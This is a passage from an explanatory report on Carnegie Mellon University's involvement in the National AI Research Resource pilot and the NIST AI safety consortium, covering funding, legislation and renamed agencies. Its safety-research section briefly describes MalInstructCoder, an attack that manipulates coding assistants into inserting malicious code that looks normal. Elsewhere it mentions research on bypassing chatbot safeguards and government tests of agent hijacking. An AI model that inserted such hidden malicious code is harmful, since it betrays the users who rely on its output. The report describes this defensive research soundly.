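| April 2021 | House hearing on research funding | Jahanian asked for shared digital infrastructure, without naming the NAIRR |
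| July 2023 | Letter urging Congress to establish the NAIRR | CMU signed |
| November 2024 | Letter for the CREATE AI Act, which would make the NAIRR permanent | CMU is not among the listed signers |
| April 2026 | New Senate version of the CREATE AI Act | CMU is not among the supporters the sponsors listed |

CMU backed the NAIRR when it was still a proposal, and again when the task force had finished and Congress had to decide. Its absence from the two later lists doesn't mean it stopped supporting the NAIRR, because such lists depend partly on whom the organizers asked. Indiana University is the only university on the 2026 list.

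No endorsement of the NAIRR by name from Jahanian has turned up, only his general support for shared research infrastructure. He was president when CMU acted in 2020 and 2023 and probably agreed with what the university did, but CMU's name on a letter doesn't make it a statement by him.

### From a pilot to something permanent

The pilot had connected more than 400 research teams and educators after 18 months, and more than 600 teams and 6,000 students after two years. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 projects. These figures show that many people want free computing, but not how many good proposals the pilot turned away or how much of the research would have happened without it. Those would be better measures of whether the country needs a larger version.

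In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for an operations center to replace the pilot's temporary arrangements. On 1 September 2026 it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. Both institutions had a member on the task force that planned the NAIRR.

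The center will build a single national website, coordinate the suppliers, train users and gradually take over the pilot's work. It will not provide the computing. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, rules out spending the award on research projects or on the hardware researchers use. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and could renew the award for another five years if funding is available.

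| | Task force plan, 2023 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An NSF-led program, with a bill pending |
| Computing, data and software | $2.25 billion of public money over six years | Mostly existing federal resources and company donations |
| Daily operations | $55–65 million a year | $35 million over five years |

An average of $7 million a year is about an eighth of even the lower figure in the plan. The comparison is a little unfair, because other NSF awards still pay for the teams that run the pilot. The larger gap is in the row above. The government has hired people to run a national resource but has not bought most of it.

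Some computing money is coming through other programs. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs that will combine computing with training. The operations center will coordinate with these hubs.

The resource's name may also change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NSF's renamed AI page, *Super Intelligence*, still lists the "National AI Research Resource Pilot". However, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026), a UC San Diego article, expands NAIRR as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing". It is the only source found for that version.

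### The CREATE AI Act

A permanent NAIRR would be much more secure if it were established by law, because a later president can revoke an executive order and an agency can drop a pilot when its budget shrinks. The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law and give it four goals: advance safe and reliable AI research, widen access, increase research capacity, and support the testing of AI systems that companies develop and deploy in the United States.

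Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker, two Democrats and two Republicans, reintroduced the bill in April 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who closed Jahanian's 2021 hearing, lead the House version. The House Science Committee approved that version 29 to 0 in late June, with an amendment to make sure the NAIRR's resources work together, according to the committee's record of the session.

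The bill had won committee approval before this unanimous vote. Axios (2024) reported that the same committee approved it in September 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee also passed it in that Congress, but it did not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. Low priority seems to be holding the bill back more than a lack of support.

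Passing the bill wouldn't secure the funding either, because Congress authorizes a program in one law and funds it each year in another. Heinrich put $30 million for the NAIRR into a spending bill for fiscal 2025, about 7 percent of one year's funding under the task force's plan.

### Public money and private companies

A fully funded NAIRR could send much of its budget to the large companies whose lead it is meant to reduce. Booker says the NAIRR will ensure that AI research "isn't shaped only by a small number of large companies", but the task force included cloud computing among the services that providers might offer. If agencies rented most of the capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, taxpayers would be paying those firms, and students would learn to work on their systems.

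The task force's design partly answers this objection, because agencies would pick the providers and could choose public centers like the one in Pittsburgh. A public center would still have to buy its chips from a company such as Nvidia, but it would own the machine and could decide who used it. Renting has advantages too, since a cloud company can replace old hardware faster than a university can. The objection is therefore a reason to watch what the agencies buy, and perhaps to reserve part of the money for public machines, but it doesn't justify giving researchers nothing.

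Companies donate resources to the NAIRR pilot. The partners that put a dollar value on their pledges offered about $57 million in total, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. These donations cost the public very little, but they let donors choose what they support. Anthropic, for example, offered access to its model Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change. Companies can also stop giving when the pilot no longer suits them. Public money would make the NAIRR less dependent on such decisions.

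The task force's budget of $433 million a year is far too little if the aim is to let universities compete with companies at building the most powerful models. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, an October 2026 article in *Fortune*. At that rate, it spends $433 million in about 17 hours. Not all of Amazon's spending is for AI, but the gap would still be very large after any plausible correction.

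It is a lot of money for NSF, though. The agency invests over $700 million a year in AI, and the task force's plan would cost about 60 percent as much. The plan spread the cost over several agencies, but if Congress told them to find the money in their existing budgets, researchers would gain computing and lose grants that pay people to run experiments. The NAIRR therefore makes sense only as an addition to research funding.

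### What it can do for safety research

A lot of useful AI safety research needs only a reasonably capable model that researchers can inspect, retrain and deliberately break, rather than one of record size. Two of the five projects NSF highlighted after two years were of this kind.

AI coding assistants write software from a user's instructions. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a system called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal, and found that this was a real risk. The attack targets the assistant itself, so checking one program after it has been written wouldn't remove the cause. A company might prefer not to publish such work about its own product, which is a good reason for others to have the computing to do it.

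The other project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, could help many more researchers. It will let them examine the calculations inside large language models as the models process text. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model reached its answer by the reasoning it gave needs access to the steps in between, which most users of commercial models don't see. The project uses DeltaAI, a computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, so professors without a large machine can study large models. This may be the best use of a shared resource, because one installation can support hundreds of experiments.

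NSF chose these examples to present the program at its best, and they don't show what share of the 800 projects concern safety. The companies' contributions are also small here. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Credits let researchers test how a finished model responds, which helps them find failures, but not inspect its internal calculations or repeat its training. An outside team that wants to learn how a leading closed model developed a dangerous behavior still needs the company's permission, no matter how much public computing the team has.

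## CMU in the NIST AI safety consortium

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought AI companies, universities and advocacy groups together in the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) to work out how to test AI systems. Outside researchers could use the consortium to seek cooperation from AI companies. CMU was one of the first members.

### What NIST can and can't do

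NIST develops measurement methods and helps industry write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. It doesn't regulate AI, so it can't license models, order companies to fix them or issue fines. Its main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organizations managing the risks of their AI systems.

A framework like that depends on good tests, and for many properties of modern AI systems there weren't any. To help fill the gap, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework, advise on how to authenticate digital content, produce benchmarks for what AI systems can do and create places to test them. Two days later, the government announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST. NIST (2023) called the institute and its consortium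 "central to those efforts".

### How the consortium was meant to work

Organizations applied to join the consortium by sending NIST a letter describing their intended role, their expertise and the data or products they would contribute. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice, says that NIST would select applicants with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. The notice asked for relevant skills but set no requirements for an applicant's safety record.

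Each member then signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under this kind of contract, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with an outside partner but can't pay it, so membership brought CMU no grant. Members could offer expertise in any of 17 fields, from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) to economic analysis. They could also contribute models, data or space for visiting researchers.

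The notice gave the consortium nine tasks, including developing benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, test environments, guidance on red-teaming and tools for authenticating digital content. It also stated that the work would be "open and transparent".

The consortium started on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members. They worked in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

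### Four CMU leaders on trustworthy AI

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Advances Trustworthy AI as Part of AI Safety Institute Consortium* quotes three deans and the vice president for research, but not Jahanian. Ramayya Krishnan, dean of the Heinz College of public policy and information systems, said making AI safe takes research across many disciplines, and he valued the consortium as a place for conversations among them. Theresa Mayer, the vice president, spoke of keeping "a human-centered focus" and realizing AI's potential while reducing its risks.

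The other two deans were more specific. Martial Hebert of the School of Computer Science called evaluation and certification "key obstacles" to "real-world deployment in safety critical applications". Bill Sanders, the engineering dean, said it is "critical" that engineered systems that use AI "be proven to be safe and trustworthy" before they are deployed, and that they should do what their makers intend "and nothing else".

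Hebert and Sanders both want better tests, Hebert because weak testing keeps useful systems off the market, and Sanders more because he worries about systems that reach the market untested. Under Sanders's rule, a system that nobody yet knows how to certify would have to wait. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude today's chatbots, since nobody can prove that a large language model will do nothing unintended. Sanders didn't say who should enforce it, and none of the four called for a law.

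### The work behind the membership

CMU already had several groups working on these problems. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center that CMU runs for the Defense Department, had recently created an AI Security Incident Response Team. The team identifies, analyzes and responds to threats that come from advances in AI. It is modeled on a team the institute set up in 1988 to coordinate responses to attacks on the early internet.

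In a December 2023 letter to CMU's supporters, published by the university, Jahanian said that Krishnan and Hebert had called that year for a national rapid response team for AI. He also wrote that CMU research on bypassing chatbots' safety measures "speaks to this need for federal oversight". That is more specific than his other known remarks on risk, though he didn't say what the oversight should consist of.

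The Software Engineering Institute also coordinates a center for "calibrated trust", which began as a pilot with the Defense Department. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance justifies. The center helps the military judge how trustworthy its AI systems are.

The third group, the Block Center for Technology and Society, had the closest ties to NIST. It held a workshop in July 2023 on putting the Risk Management Framework into practice. In February 2024 it helped run another on red-teaming generative AI, followed by a white paper to support the guidelines NIST was writing.

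Some CMU researchers were not confident in red-teaming. A month before the university joined the consortium, Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues, all at CMU, published *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They wrote that significant questions remained about what the term means and what role the practice could play in regulation. The objection is serious for NIST because a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model however thorough or weak the attack was.

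### A $6 million center for measuring AI

NIST later funded this work at CMU through a separate grant program. In September 2024 it awarded $6 million for the AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), which is housed at the Heinz College with Krishnan as research director. The award equals a little over 1 percent of the federal research money CMU now spends in a year.

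This time Carnegie Mellon quoted Jahanian. He looked forward to research that would "enable the trustworthy deployment of AI-driven decisions and systems", and said the center's standards and tools would help people understand and trust new technology. His absence from the consortium announcement is therefore weak evidence that he was reluctant to work with NIST on AI.

AIMSEC aims to improve the science of managing AI risk, try out evaluation methods with outside partners, and turn those methods into software and training. AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases. Evaluators first define what the system is for and what data it needs. They then test the model on existing data to see whether it deserves further work. Next, they have technical and subject experts try to break it. Finally, they run a field test to see how the system affects its users and the communities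 around them.

In September 2026 the center introduced MARS, an open-source environment for testing AI systems, and in October it planned a 120-person workshop with Microsoft Research on evaluating AI agents. Krishnan and Rema Padman introduced a method that helps smaller models reach up to 86 percent of a large model's performance on clinical tasks, which could help small and rural hospitals.

It's harder to tell what work the $6 million grant funded. AIMSEC lists papers by "affiliated faculty", including a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate computers, but a professor's affiliation doesn't show that the grant paid for a paper. MARS is the clearest product because AIMSEC presents it as the center's own. Its value will depend on whether other laboratories use it.

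### New names and a narrower mission

The institute and the consortium have both changed names since 2024.

| | Institute | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AISIC |
| May 2026 | CAISI | NIST AI Consortium |
| Late 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST AI Consortium |

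The institute's director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, amid reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people. In March, NIST sent consortium members a new agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The old agreement had strongly encouraged work on the problem of models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth.

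In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement welcoming the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name".

The US government has kept the parts of AI safety that concern security and dropped most of the parts that concern fairness. A CAISI-led taskforce on AI and national security has grown to include more than 10 agencies. NIST (2026) describes tests of whether models could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. In November 2026 the center, by then called CAISSI, published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could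 do without it. Britain made a similar change in priorities in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The center is still not authorized by law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte that would authorize it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

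### What happened to the consortium

The consortium did much less in public. It had more than 290 members by its first in-person meeting, in December 2024. Some presented work there on a voluntary template for reporting risks, testing whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and safeguards against misuse. NIST's summary of the meeting lists the topics but not the presenters.

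Almost nothing more came out for about a year and a half. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* says NIST hadn't shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, given the December summary, but one summary falls well short of the open and transparent work that was promised.

NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026 with six task groups and an emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. One task group will write early drafts of testing standards, which private standards bodies will finish. Another will write templates for documenting models and datasets. The chemical and biological security group is restarting, so some of the earlier safety work will continue. NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests it had largely stopped.

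The consortium is not known to have published any guideline, benchmark or dataset under its own name. NIST published guidance in 2024, including a draft on the misuse of powerful models, but it credits the supporting work to a public working group it had set up before the consortium existed.

### Looking for CMU's contribution

There is also no public record of CMU contributing to a consortium product. The closest thing is the Block Center's white paper on red-teaming, which was meant for NIST's guidelines and came out shortly after CMU joined, but the Block Center and another CMU program produced it on their own.

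CMU also has an individual research or data agreement with CAISI, which tests AI for the government. NIST's March 2026 update lists CMU among a handful of organizations with such agreements, including the think tank RAND and the evaluator METR, and counts the consortium's 290 or so members separately. The individual agreements can give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI, another partner, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through its agreement in October 2026. No similar product from CMU has appeared so far.

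Access to companies' models also depends mostly on direct agreements. Under its agreements with leading AI companies, CAISI can test models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so that it can try to break the safeguards. Under its founding notice, the consortium asks members to contribute models, data or expertise, but doesn't require a company to provide access to its best model.

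### What membership says about a university

The case for a broad consortium is that some problems are too basic for companies to compete over. If every company tests its models differently, buyers can't compare the results, so a shared method helps everybody. NIST has run such groups in other fields, including one on measuring the human genome. Universities can contribute people who understand the tests and don't sell the models. A group with many kinds of members may also notice harms that a few large companies would miss.

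But the consortium admits almost anyone with relevant skills, so CMU's membership is weak evidence of what it believes. The members include both OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's best.

Membership can also make a company look more careful than it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. The federation, itself a consortium member, wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address the problem more directly than adding members to a voluntary group. Krishnan and two colleagues made a related proposal in October 2026 for a national network of accredited sites where organizations could test software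 safely.

CMU's decision to stay in the consortium is a little more informative than its decision to join, because it probably read the new terms and accepted them. NIST asked existing members to sign an amended agreement in 2026, and its 20 October list has only about 190 names. Carnegie Mellon is on it, but Stanford's AI institute, a founding member, is not. NIST doesn't explain the missing names, and some organizations may just have been slow to sign.

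Those terms make it harder to learn anything else. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say that members may describe their part in the consortium only in a fixed statement, and that "any further public statements should not be made". Members must also send opinion pieces to NIST for clearance. The rule reasonably guards against companies advertising membership as a government endorsement, but it treats a university like a company with a product to sell. CMU could clear up most of the uncertainty by publishing which of its researchers take part and what they have worked on, but the agreement appears to forbid this.
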